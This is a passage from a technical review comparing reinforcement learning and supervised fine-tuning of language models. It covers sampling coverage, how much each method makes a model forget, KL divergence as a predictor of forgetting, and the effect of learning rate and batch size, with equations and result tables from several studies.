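$$\pi_0(y)^{\,1-\gamma/\beta}$$

If $\gamma$ is half of $\beta$, the 9-to-1 ratio between algebra and geometry shrinks to 3 to 1. They found that a bonus for all unlikely responses, right or wrong, helped on Countdown, an arithmetic game with many solutions, but hurt on MATH-500. Their full method, which also adjusts the reward for wrong responses, improved both pass@1 and pass@k on every model and dataset they tested, by up to 6.7% on AIME 2024. They report that the unlikeliness reward worked on some tasks but failed on mathematical reasoning, so success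 with Lean proofs may not carry over.

Plyusov and colleagues use a simpler remedy that doesn't identify rare responses. They multiply every advantage in a group by $(1-s)^\gamma$, where $s$ is the share of correct responses and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the effect. This reduces the influence of problems that the model already solves often. With groups of eight on Qwen2.5-7B, average pass@256 on mathematics rose from 64.1% to 70.3% without extra sampling.

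These gains suggest that much of the lost coverage comes from how GRPO weights the responses it samples, which a developer can change. But rewarding rare correct responses does not directly reinforce a strategy that the model never samples.

### A test that would settle the dispute

To settle the dispute, an experiment would have to track a particular strategy, because a change in coverage can come from formatting, guessing or a different mix of old strategies. Researchers could pretrain small models themselves, as Zhao, Meterez and colleagues did, and control how often the strategy appears in the pretraining data. They would need to measure how often the model uses the strategy before RL, and draw a second set of responses from the initial model as a baseline. The RL run would use no hints or teacher solutions.

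The number of responses in a run sets a rough threshold for how rare a strategy can be and still be likely to appear. Cheng and colleagues drew about 1.6 million responses in 200 training steps. In a run of that size, a general strategy with a rate of one in 100,000 would appear about 16 times, while one with a rate of one in 100 million would have less than a 2% chance of appearing at all. Direct sampling can't easily measure such a low rate, but researchers could split the strategy into steps, supply the earlier steps, and measure how often the model takes the next one.

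If only the one-in-100,000 strategy becomes common, RL is amplifying what it happened to sample. If the one-in-100-million strategy becomes common in several independent runs, RL must first have made it more likely by rewarding something else, such as the skills the strategy combines. That would refute the claim that RL can only strengthen behaviours within practical reach of the initial model. The researchers should also vary how many training problems each strategy solves. If Cheng and colleagues are right, a strategy that solves more problems should be able to overtake one that was initially more common.

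## The view that training on a model's own samples protects old abilities

RL can remove a strategy that a model used to rely on, as it did with the lost sorting problem, but it usually harms performance on tasks outside the training data less than SFT does. Shenfeld and colleagues (ICLR 2026) and Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) both concluded that this is because RL trains on the model's own samples, but they explain the effect differently.

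### Old benchmarks during new training

Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, one task at a time. SFT and RL used the same prompts. The RL method was GRPO, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. For SFT, the mathematics demonstrations came from DeepSeek's R1 and the chemistry demonstrations from GPT-4o, both far larger than the model being trained. Six benchmarks measured forgetting by testing common sense (HellaSwag and WinoGrande), general knowledge (MMLU), truthfulness (TruthfulQA), instruction following (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval).

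RL raised accuracy on the new task while barely changing scores on the old benchmarks. SFT reached similar accuracy only with large drops in those scores. The difference was largest on mathematics, where even small gains from SFT came with large drops. On chemistry and tool use, SFT did little harm at first but a great deal as it approached its best accuracy. The trade-off from SFT on chemistry was the same for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. A robot-control model trained to pick up a can and then tested on opening and closing drawers also forgot less with RL.

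Mathematics may be the worst case because its demonstrations came from R1, which writes long chains of reasoning that a 3-billion-parameter chat model would almost never produce. SFT therefore had to change the model's style as well as its accuracy.

### Five right answers for one digit

Training a language model repeatedly takes a lot of compute, and RL runs on language models rarely reach convergence. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore built a toy task, ParityMNIST, to make about 500 measurements per method. A small network is given a picture of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 6, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. They first trained the network on 500 digit pictures and 500 pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone. They measured forgetting as the fall in its accuracy on clothing.

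The task has many perfect solutions, and some are much further from the initial network than others. Suppose that, when shown an even digit, the initial network gives each even digit a probability of 16% and each odd digit 4%, so it is right 80% of the time. The table shows three ways of being right every time. The KL divergence is calculated with the trained network first because the other order gives infinity for a network that never makes mistakes.

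| Output for an even digit | KL(trained ‖ initial) |
|---|---|
| Each even digit, 20% of the time | 0.22 |
| 0 or 4, each 50% of the time | 1.14 |
| Always 0 | 1.83 |

The RL reward is the same for all three, but in SFT, whoever writes the labels chooses between them. Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT with labels like those in the second and third rows, and also with "oracle" labels drawn from the initial network's own probabilities, conditioned on correctness. Here, the oracle labels give the first row.

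On the digit task, the results for all the methods fell on one curve when forgetting was plotted against KL(initial ‖ trained). A quadratic fit accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The two arbitrary labelings produced different trade-offs between learning and forgetting, but their results lay on the same curve. KL in the other direction predicted forgetting almost as well (R² = 0.93), so the experiment gives little reason to prefer one direction. Changes in the weights or internal activations were much weaker predictors, with R² values between 0.34 and 0.58.

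SFT on the oracle labels gave a better trade-off than any other method, including RL. SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained network matched RL. So in this toy task, RL's advantage came from the solution it reached, and SFT could reach that solution too with the right labels.

The evidence from language models is weaker. The quadratic fit had an R² of only 0.71 there, and Shenfeld and colleagues tried neither oracle demonstrations nor SFT on an RL model's outputs. Chen and colleagues came close to the latter by running SFT on responses that a model generated during a GRPO run. This produced slightly less learning and slightly more forgetting than GRPO did.

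### Does RL find the nearest solution?

Shenfeld and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why RL stays close to the initial model. They describe policy gradient as two alternating steps. The first conditions the current policy on correctness, which gives the closest distribution that is always right. The second finds the policy closest to that distribution among those the network can represent. If these steps continue, the policy converges to

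$$\pi^\dagger = \arg\min_{\pi \in P^* \cap \Pi} \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $P^*$ is the set of policies that are always correct, $\Pi$ the set the network can represent, and $\pi_0$ the initial model. In other words, RL would find the nearest perfect solution.

The proof assumes that the second step, the projection, is completed in every round. In practice, RL takes a small gradient step towards the conditioned distribution, then samples again from the updated model. In the earlier example with four responses, A, B and D are correct and start with probabilities of 0.50, 0.05 and 0.001. A full projection reaches the conditioned distribution in one round, whereas plain gradient ascent ends with nearly all the probability on A.

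| Final policy | A | B | D | KL(trained ‖ initial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full projection | 0.907 | 0.091 | 0.0018 | 0.60 |
| Plain policy gradient, in the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| SFT on D, in the limit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6.91 |

In this example, policy gradient ends up much closer to the original model than SFT on a rare demonstration does, though it doesn't find the closest solution. It has no advantage over SFT on A, the model's most likely correct response, because both converge to the same policy.

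The distance from the nearest solution can be much larger than in this example. In the limit, the extra KL is $-\ln s$, where $s$ is the most likely correct response's share of the total initial probability of correct responses. If that share is only 1%, the extra KL is about 4.6.

The theorem also holds for imperfect projections if the sum of their errors is finite. Plain ascent doesn't meet this condition in the example, because its error shrinks roughly as one over the number of steps, and the sum of such errors grows without limit. Meeting the condition wouldn't be enough either, because if an early error changes the ratio of A to B, later projections preserve the new ratio instead of restoring the old one. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge a different limitation, that the policies a neural network can represent don't have the geometry the proof requires.

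The toy experiment also supports this. If RL had found the nearest solution, it should have forgotten as much as SFT on the oracle labels did, but it forgot more. This is likely because RL widened small initial differences between the five correct digits.

### Large losses under SFT

Chen and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows their results for the two largest models. Each cell gives the gain on the training task, then the average loss on the other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement.

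| Model | Training task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Following instructions (IFEval) | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Arithmetic game (Countdown) | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Following instructions (IFEval) | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
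| Qwen 2.5 7B | General knowledge (MMLU) | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Arithmetic game (Countdown) | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

Training Llama on MMLU with SFT raised its MMLU score by 11.1 points but lowered its performance on other tasks by 38.5 points. GRPO raised the MMLU score more, with no measurable loss on other tasks. SFT produced larger gains than GRPO when either Llama or Qwen was trained to follow instructions, and slightly larger gains when Qwen was trained on MMLU, but it caused more forgetting each time.

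Some of these losses probably reflect a change in how the model responds more than a loss of knowledge. Chen and colleagues also tested the models on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to an ordinary request over GPT-4's. Llama won 41.6% of these comparisons before training, 42.0% after GRPO on Countdown and 0.0% after SFT on Countdown. The same SFT lowered Qwen's win rate from 36.5% to 0.4%. A model that had only lost knowledge would still win sometimes. One would expect a score of zero if the model had started answering every request as though it were an arithmetic puzzle.

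These GRPO runs included a KL penalty, but removing it made little difference to their stability, except when Llama was trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues also saw little forgetting without any penalty. An explicit penalty is therefore not the main reason that models forget less under RL.

### Own samples or bad examples?

RL also differs from SFT in how it uses wrong responses, and the rival explanation is based on this difference. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training* (Lai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also found that RL causes less forgetting than SFT, in models that take both images and text, and attributes this to the way RL uses rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues interpret this as a claim that learning from bad responses protects old abilities, while Chen and colleagues interpret it as a claim that the way the advantage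 is calculated implicitly restrains the updates.

To separate the two explanations, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions.

| | Learns from correct responses only | Also learns from wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
| The current model's samples | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
| Fixed responses | SFT | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. The two on-policy methods, 1–0 Reinforce and GRPO, reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence from the initial model. So forgetting depended on whether the model being trained generated the responses, and including wrong responses in training made little difference.

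It isn't very surprising that 1–0 Reinforce matches GRPO, because subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the average policy gradient. On any one prompt, the two methods push the model in the same direction on average, and GRPO's negative weights mainly make the updates less noisy. The SimPO result is more informative because it shows that including wrong responses in the training data isn't enough to protect old abilities. But those responses came from another model, so the test doesn't show what would happen if SimPO used a fixed set of the model's own mistakes. It also covers only one task.

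Chen and colleagues replied to Lai and colleagues with the REINFORCE runs in the table above. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, wrong responses contribute nothing to the REINFORCE update, so this is nearly the same algorithm as 1–0 Reinforce, tested on other models and tasks. The best comparison is Qwen on Countdown, where the gains are similar. REINFORCE gained 11.9 points without forgetting, while SFT gained 10.4 and lost 29.2. Llama's REINFORCE run on Countdown is much weaker evidence, because it gained only 7.5 points against GRPO's 60.4, and so little learning would be expected to cause little forgetting.

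One result is partly consistent with the rival view. When Llama was trained to follow instructions, REINFORCE and GRPO produced similar gains, but REINFORCE lost 7.7 points on other tasks and GRPO lost 3.4. GRPO's advantage estimate may have helped limit the loss, although both methods lost far less than SFT, which lost 27.8 points.

### Why the model's own old samples aren't enough

Chen and colleagues found that self-SFT caused heavy forgetting. After training on MMLU, the 1-billion-parameter Llama lost 34.6 points elsewhere with self-SFT, compared with 28.9 after SFT on a 70-billion-parameter model's responses and 0.3 after GRPO. With enough samples, self-SFT has the same target as SFT on the oracle labels in ParityMNIST, and it should have caused very little forgetting if only the source of the responses mattered.

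The number of samples may explain why the same target gave opposite results. A ParityMNIST answer is one of ten digits, so a modest number of labels represents the oracle distribution well. Chen and colleagues drew five responses per prompt, discarded the wrong ones, and trained on the rest twice. A few long responses are a tiny part of what the model could have written, and SFT can keep lowering its loss by making those exact strings more likely. The learning rate may also be a cause, and some researchers think it explains much of the forgetting blamed on SFT.

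In *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026) similarly report that having the initial model rewrite the training documents in its own words didn't reliably reduce forgetting.

Resampling worked much better. In Chen and colleagues' Iterative-SFT, the current model writes new responses at the start of each epoch, and SFT trains it on the correct ones. They tested this on instruction following and general knowledge, using Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The models matched or exceeded ordinary SFT's accuracy on the target task, with little or no more forgetting than under GRPO. Generating responses once per epoch is also more efficient than generating them at every step, because the developer can do it in large batches.

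But with resampling, the responses come from a more recent model and are also new in every epoch. Drawing a new set from the initial model each epoch would separate these effects. If that also prevented forgetting, variety would be the cause, and the responses wouldn't need to come from the current model. Chen and colleagues didn't include this comparison. They also ran Iterative-SFT for as many rounds as it needed, while the other SFT runs stopped after two epochs.

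### One peak or two

Chen and colleagues try to explain why RL seems to preserve old abilities better than SFT, when the objectives of the two methods suggest the opposite. SFT minimises the forward KL to its target, which heavily penalises a model for missing anything the target does. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, which penalises a model for doing things the target doesn't. A model can therefore keep the reverse KL fairly low by matching one part of the target and ignoring the rest, which could include its old abilities.

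One study of this view uses a model so simple that each response is a point on a number line. In the ideal final model, the old abilities are a Gaussian (bell curve) peak at −3 with 75% of the probability, and the new task is a Gaussian peak at 3.5 with the other 25%. SFT trains only on points from the new peak, while RL trains on points sampled from the model itself. Learning is the increase in the model's overlap with the new peak, and forgetting is the decrease in its overlap with the old peak, with overlap measured from 0 to 1.

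In the first version, the model has a single peak, starting at −3.2. It can learn the new task only by moving or widening that peak, so forgetting is unavoidable. By the time the overlap with the new peak had grown by 0.9, SFT had lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old one and RL had lost 0.70. As expected from the reasoning about KL, SFT forgot slightly less because it widened the peak to cover both places, while RL moved it more fully to the new one.

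In the second version, the model starts with two peaks. The larger, at −3.5, nearly matches the old abilities, and the smaller is at 0.5. RL shifts the smaller peak to 3.5 and barely changes the larger one, because points sampled from the larger peak are already about where they should be. SFT trains only on points near 3.5. It widens the smaller peak to reach them, then moves probability from the larger peak to the smaller one. For the same gain of 0.9, SFT reduced the overlap with the old abilities by 0.12.

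The two versions give different results because a model with a single peak must move it away from the old abilities to learn the new task, while a model with a spare peak can move that one instead. Chen and colleagues argue that language models are more like the second version, since they already produce many different kinds of response. When the spare peak started further from the new task, RL began to cause forgetting too, which fits the earlier discussion of rare behaviours.

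The comparison was slightly uneven. SFT used a learning rate 15 times as high as RL's because it didn't learn the new peak within 1,000 steps at RL's rate.

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse the two-peak model mathematically. Let $\beta$ be the share of probability that the model gives to the old peak. If the peaks don't overlap, the SFT loss on new data is

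$$\ln \frac{1}{1-\beta} + \text{a term that doesn't depend on } \beta$$

The first term is 1.39 when $\beta$ is 0.75 and falls to zero as $\beta$ does. SFT therefore keeps reducing the old share until nothing is left, even if the model already represents both peaks perfectly. For RL, the corresponding term is

$$\beta \ln\frac{\beta}{\alpha} + (1-\beta)\ln\frac{1-\beta}{1-\alpha}$$

which is lowest when $\beta$ equals $\alpha$, the old peak's share of the target. They also prove that RL disturbs the position of a correct old peak very little, and that the disturbance shrinks exponentially as the peaks move apart.

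But $\alpha$ is part of RL's target in this analysis, so that target explicitly includes the old abilities, while SFT's target leaves them out. If a fraction $\lambda$ of the SFT data comes from the old peak, SFT settles at $\beta = \lambda$ and keeps the old abilities as well. The result is therefore partly due to the difference in targets, not just to on-policy sampling. Chen and colleagues describe the target in their own simulation inconsistently, as the new peak in one place and as the whole mixture in another.

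The explanation also doesn't fully fit their experiments. RL is equivalent to minimising a reverse KL only when it has a KL penalty, but they found that GRPO forgets about as little without the penalty as with it. The penalty also applies only to prompts from the new task, while the abilities at risk are mostly needed for other prompts. The two-peak model has only one prompt, so it suits cases where a new style of response takes over on every prompt, as seems to have happened with SFT on Countdown.

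### How well KL predicts forgetting

Shenfeld and colleagues argue that how much a model forgets is determined by its KL divergence from the initial model, measured on the new task. They call this an "empirical forgetting law". If it held generally, a developer could monitor forgetting without testing any old tasks.

Chen and colleagues measured the same quantity in their own runs and found a correlation with forgetting of 0.52. A straight line with that correlation accounts for only 27% of the variation. Their detailed results for the two smallest models show where KL succeeds and fails:

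| Model and training task | Self-SFT: KL / loss | SFT: KL / loss | GRPO: KL / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, IFEval | 52.4 / 6.9 | 61.1 / 26.2 | 2.6 / 1.6 |
| Llama 1B, MMLU | 39.3 / 34.6 | 48.4 / 28.9 | 4.1 / 0.3 |
| Llama 1B, Countdown | 796.7 / 25.3 | 1254.7 / 24.2 | 70.6 / −0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, IFEval | 25.0 / 3.0 | 47.8 / 6.2 | 1.5 / 0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, MMLU | 3.0 / 14.0 | 9.2 / 11.9 | 0.4 / 0.5 |
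| Qwen 1.5B, Countdown | 896.1 / 19.5 | 846.6 / 29.5 | 34.9 / 0.9 |

GRPO had the lowest KL and the least forgetting in every row. But KL did not reliably predict which of the two SFT variants would forget less. In four of the six rows, the variant with the higher KL forgot less.

The amount of forgetting at a given KL also differs between tasks. Qwen forgot almost nothing at a KL of 34.9 on Countdown but lost 14 points at a KL of 3.0 on MMLU. Combining the tasks therefore makes the correlation hard to interpret, and a developer couldn't use one KL threshold for all of them.

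Padmanabhan and colleagues looked for the same relationship in models that learned new facts from documents. They used invented news stories that contradict facts the models had already learned (KUP) and biomedical texts (BioASQ). For each combination of model, document collection and test, they calculated the correlation between KL on the training documents and forgetting.

| Model | Documents | Following instructions | Mathematics |
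|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | +0.22 | +0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | +0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | +0.51 | +0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

A negative value means that models with a larger KL forgot less. Each correlation comes from only six models, as Padmanabhan and colleagues acknowledge. With six points, a correlation must be above about 0.81 or below about -0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these is. Some of the BioASQ runs also had little forgetting to predict. For example, Llama's instruction-following score was 85.25% both before and after ordinary fine-tuning. All the models were trained with variants of fine-tuning and distillation, so the study can't show whether KL separates RL from SFT, but it adds to the doubt about whether KL can rank different kinds of SFT.

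They also found that fine-tuning mostly damaged instruction following, mathematics and programming, which the models had largely acquired after pretraining. On three of the four models, the more an ability had improved after pretraining, the more fine-tuning tended to reduce it, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. These figures somewhat overstate the relationship, because the improvement and the reduction are both calculated from the same score before fine-tuning. Even so, a single KL value does not show which abilities are at risk.

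Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, object to measuring KL on the new task at all. Two models could have the same KL on chemistry questions, although one had changed only its chemistry answers and the other had also changed how it writes programs. They argue that forgetting depends on how responses to old tasks change, and prove a bound on it:

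$$|\text{change in old-task reward}| \le B\sqrt{\tfrac{H}{2}\,\bar{D}}$$

Here $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the maximum response length in tokens, and $\bar{D}$ is the average KL per token on old-task prompts, with the earlier model as the first argument. For rewards between 0 and 1 and responses of 500 tokens, the loss is guaranteed to be at most 16 points if $\bar{D}$ is 0.0001, but only below 50 points if $\bar{D}$ is 0.001. KL on the new task can be used in place of $\bar{D}$ only if the new and old tasks are similar.

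This objection doesn't explain away the fit that Shenfeld and colleagues found. Tasks share a network's parameters, so a large change on one set of prompts often comes with changes on others. In the toy task, they found that individual training steps with a larger KL change on digits tended to point more in the direction that increased the error on clothing. They say they still lack a mechanistic account of why.

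Luo and colleagues also challenge the claim that RL generally protects old abilities. They trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and standard RL still caused substantial forgetting. A KL penalty on the current task didn't prevent this and made new tasks harder to learn. They suggest that earlier tests were too easy because Lai and colleagues used datasets released two to seven years before the model, whose pretraining data may have included similar examples.

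*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion for robot-control models. Forgetting stayed low when on-policy RL was combined with a large pretrained model and LoRA, a method that restricts training to a small number of added parameters, but removing any of the three made forgetting severe.

### Inside the network

If KL doesn't reliably predict forgetting, changes inside the network might explain it better. Shenfeld and colleagues compared each trained model's representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the initial model's, using a similarity score on which 1 means the relationships between paragraphs are unchanged. The RL model scored 0.94 and the SFT model 0.56, although their accuracy on the new task was similar.

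Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. They used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and the same collection of science questions as Shenfeld and colleagues. To identify the heads that matter for an answer, they altered a question, for instance by swapping the molecule in it, and found which heads' activations they had to replace to change the answer to match. They call the selected heads a circuit.

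The initial model's circuit had 297 heads, about half the total. The new circuit contained 52% of those heads after SFT and 68% after RL, and the RL model also forgot less. But the RL model had the larger KL from the initial model, measured on old-task prompts, where Luo and colleagues would measure it. This is consistent with the bound, which limits how much a model can forget at a given KL but doesn't require any forgetting. It is, however, a counterexample to the idea that the model with the larger KL must have forgotten more.

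The RL run began from the SFT model, so the comparison is between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL. It suggests that RL can restore some of what SFT disrupted, which is a different claim from RL doing less damage than SFT when both start from the same model. The KL result is also harder to interpret, because the RL model's distance from the initial model includes the effects of both stages.

The overlap figures also need a baseline. A random set of heads the size of the SFT circuit would contain 46% of the initial circuit, not far below the 52% that Rojas Nunez and colleagues found. For the RL circuit, the overlap was 68%, compared with 51% expected by chance. The researchers don't report how much the circuit changes when they repeat the search on the same model, so some of the apparent disruption could come from the search itself. They also found the circuits using chemistry questions, the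 task the models were learning. The abilities that SFT damaged may depend on other heads, so linking the preserved heads to the preserved abilities would require finding circuits for the old tasks too.

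## The view that data and training settings cause the forgetting

Some researchers argue that the choice of learning rate, batch size and demonstrations caused most of the forgetting in these SFT runs, and that a model can learn from another model's responses while keeping nearly all its old abilities.

### Smaller updates, and more of them

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, repeated earlier forgetting experiments but changed two SFT settings, the learning rate and the batch size (the number of responses each update averages over). They held training at two epochs, so a smaller batch meant more updates.

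In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained to use software tools, and its old abilities were tested on six benchmarks, including instruction following (IFEval). The table gives percentage scores, averaged over three runs for the trained models.

| | Tool use | Average of the six old benchmarks | IFEval alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 41.24 | 64.97 | 73.26 |
| SFT, learning rate $5\times10^{-5}$, batch of 64 | 67.35 | 54.26 | 40.05 |
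| SFT, learning rate $10^{-5}$, batch of 16 | 66.32 | 63.54 | 69.86 |

With the lower settings, the model scored 1.03 points lower on tool use but 9.27 points higher on the old abilities. The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is a single question. A developer who chose settings by the tool-use score alone would pick the higher ones, and the model would lose almost half its IFEval score.

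Joshi and colleagues also revisited four of Chen and colleagues' experiments, using the same training data. Each cell below gives the gain on the training task, then the average loss on five other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is a slight improvement. The first SFT column shows results from a reconstruction of the original settings, with a batch size of 128.

| Model and training task | SFT, original settings | SFT, retuned | GRPO |
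|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 9.3 / 33.0 | 12.1 / −0.6 | 12.0 / 1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 22.6 / 25.9 | 18.2 / 1.6 | 21.4 / 2.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, MMLU | 4.3 / 24.0 | 6.2 / 2.7 | 8.7 / 0.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, IFEval | 26.3 / 20.8 | 24.6 / 3.9 | 21.6 / 0.3 |

Retuning removed at least 81% of the forgetting in every row. With the larger Llama on MMLU, it also increased the gain. SFT matched GRPO there, with no loss on the other tasks.

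In each of the other three rows, SFT did worse than GRPO on at least one measure. GRPO gained about 3 points more when the larger Llama learned to follow instructions, and did better on both measures when the smaller Llama trained on MMLU. When the smaller Llama learned to follow instructions, SFT gained 3 points more but also lost 3.6 points more. So the settings explain most of the original gap but not all.

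An earlier study by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, found a similar effect with medical calculations. They fine-tuned three models with 3 or 4 billion parameters on about 10,000 worked examples of calculating a value, such as a risk score, from a short patient note. At a learning rate of $5\times10^{-6}$, the models averaged 55.8% on the medical test and 38.1% on a general set covering instructions, school mathematics and programming. At $10^{-6}$, they averaged 53.4% and 69.2%. The higher rate therefore raised the medical average by 2.4 points but lowered the general average by 31.1. For one of the three models, Gemma 3 4B, the lower rate was better on both tests.

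No learning rate is safe in every setup. The rate that caused so much forgetting in these experiments is half the rate at which Joshi and colleagues' tool-use model kept nearly all its old abilities. The models, demonstrations and old-task tests all differed.

Lin and colleagues also prove a bound that helps to explain why step size matters. For a fixed improvement $\Delta_\star$ in how well the model predicts the new data, its predictions of the old data get worse by at most

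$$k_1\,\Delta_\star + k_2\,\Delta_\star^2\,\lambda$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of each step and $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the model and data. Smaller steps shrink the second term but leave the first alone. The guarantee therefore never reaches zero forgetting, and Lin and colleagues do find cases where a small rate still causes some. They also find cases where it noticeably reduces the gain on the new task.

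### Why a lower rate fell short before

Chen and colleagues had already tried a smaller learning rate and found that the model then learned too little, even with more epochs. Batch size may explain much of this disagreement. Over two epochs, a batch size of 16 gives eight times as many updates as a batch size of 128, which would need 16 epochs to reach the same number.

On MMLU with the larger Llama, the retuned run took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the learning rate, so the learning rates summed over the run were about 1.6 times as large as with the original settings. The model therefore didn't keep its old abilities simply because it trained less. Training in small steps, with a new gradient calculated after each one, seems to have mattered.

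The two tests also used different data. Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate for self-SFT, while Joshi and colleagues lowered it for SFT on a larger model's responses. Neither group tested self-SFT with both a low learning rate and a small batch.

Joshi and colleagues partly confirm the earlier finding. When they trained a model on chemistry questions for a third epoch at a low learning rate, it improved slightly more but still didn't match the best two-epoch result at a higher rate. Using fewer epochs at a high rate wouldn't prevent the worst forgetting, because it began early in training.

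SFT can still cause a lot of forgetting in practice. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average loss of 33.2 points in general abilities. On requests that combined a mathematics problem with formatting instructions, SFT raised the share of correct answers from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the instructions. Only a search over training settings can show how much of this forgetting is unavoidable.

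### On-policy training can forget too

If on-policy data were enough to protect old abilities, an on-policy method should preserve them at any learning rate that teaches the new task. Joshi and colleagues tested this with self-distillation fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own responses and a copy that has seen the demonstration supplies the target probabilities. They compared it with ordinary SFT on chemistry questions, tool use and American bar exam questions. For each method, they chose the settings that maximised the gain on the new task minus the average loss across nine kinds of old ability.

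| Task | SFT, 7B | Self-distillation, 7B | SFT, 14B | Self-distillation, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 / 1.4 | 37.0 / 3.2 | 26.5 / 1.3 | 29.8 / 3.1 |
| Tool use | 28.5 / 2.8 | 28.5 / 2.1 | 7.6 / 1.6 | 6.9 / 2.0 |
| Bar exam | 23.3 / 9.9 | 26.7 / 5.4 | 19.9 / 5.3 | 24.6 / 3.0 |

Each cell gives the gain and then the loss for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 or 14 billion parameters. The methods gave similar results on chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, self-distillation produced larger gains and smaller losses at both model sizes. The smaller model's score on competition mathematics fell by 19 points after SFT on the bar exam, compared with 2 points after self-distillation.

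Self-distillation also worked across a wider range of learning rates without severe forgetting. But at high rates it damaged old abilities too, which is good evidence against the strongest version of the on-policy explanation, that training on the model's own responses is enough to protect them. It is weaker evidence about RL, because self-distillation gives the model a target for every token and RL gives it only a reward.

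Scores fell most on tests in which the model has to write something. At the highest learning rate, scores on instruction following, programming, mathematics and two safety tests fell by 20 to 49 points on average, depending on the task and method. Scores on tests that only compare the probabilities of fixed answers fell by 3 to 8 points. As in Chen and colleagues' Countdown runs, the models may have lost more of their ability to give a usable answer than of the knowledge behind it. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing this with multiple-choice versions of the same tasks.

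### What a fair comparison needs

Joshi and colleagues searched for good SFT settings but ran GRPO at only one setting per task. A fair test would also vary GRPO's learning rate, batch size, KL penalty and number of samples per prompt, using the same selection rule and a similar budget for both methods. GRPO was already ahead on at least one measure in three of the four rows, and apart from noise, searching over its settings could only widen that lead or leave it unchanged.

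Researchers should choose settings on one set of questions and report results on another. Otherwise, the more settings they try, the more likely they are to pick a run that did well by luck. Joshi and colleagues used separate questions for most benchmarks in their main comparison, but the tool-use test was too small to split. Their comparison with self-distillation was fairer in one respect, because they tried twice as many settings for self-distillation as for SFT.

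How the methods compare also depends on how much forgetting the developer will accept. On the bar exam, the 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.3 points with SFT and 8.6 with self-distillation when the average loss had to stay below 2 points. With a limit of 3 points, SFT still gained 7.3, but self-distillation gained 18.5. A single pair of runs can't show this, so researchers need to compare the methods across the whole trade-off between learning and forgetting.

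Shenfeld and colleagues compared trade-offs across dozens of runs per method, so the objection about settings applies less strongly to them than to Chen and colleagues. Shenfeld and colleagues found their largest gap on mathematics, with long demonstrations from R1. Joshi and colleagues didn't repeat that experiment, and they also left out Countdown, where Chen and colleagues saw some of the heaviest losses. The published SFT demonstrations for Countdown contain answers without reasoning, so a model trained on them can't learn the task as it could under GRPO, where it is free to write out its reasoning.

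Choosing settings this way requires testing the abilities the developer wants to keep. Joshi and colleagues looked for a warning sign that wouldn't need such tests, but neither the size of the parameter changes nor the loss on the new task separated the harmful runs from the harmless ones. A few tests may be enough, though, because three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests, led to the same choice of settings as testing all nine kinds of ability. A simple search also cut the number of SFT runs per task from 21 to four, although on the bar exam its gain minus loss was 2.7 points below the best value.

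### Tokens that contradict a confident model

The safe learning rate also depends on the demonstrations. In a second theorem, Lin and colleagues show that, for a fixed limit on forgetting, the largest safe learning rate is proportional to $1/\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is the average number of tokens per demonstration to which the model assigns low probability. Four times as many of these tokens would therefore halve the largest safe learning rate. This fits one of their experiments, on classifying products for an online shop, in which a wider range of learning rates was safe when the demonstrations contained only the correct label and no reasoning.

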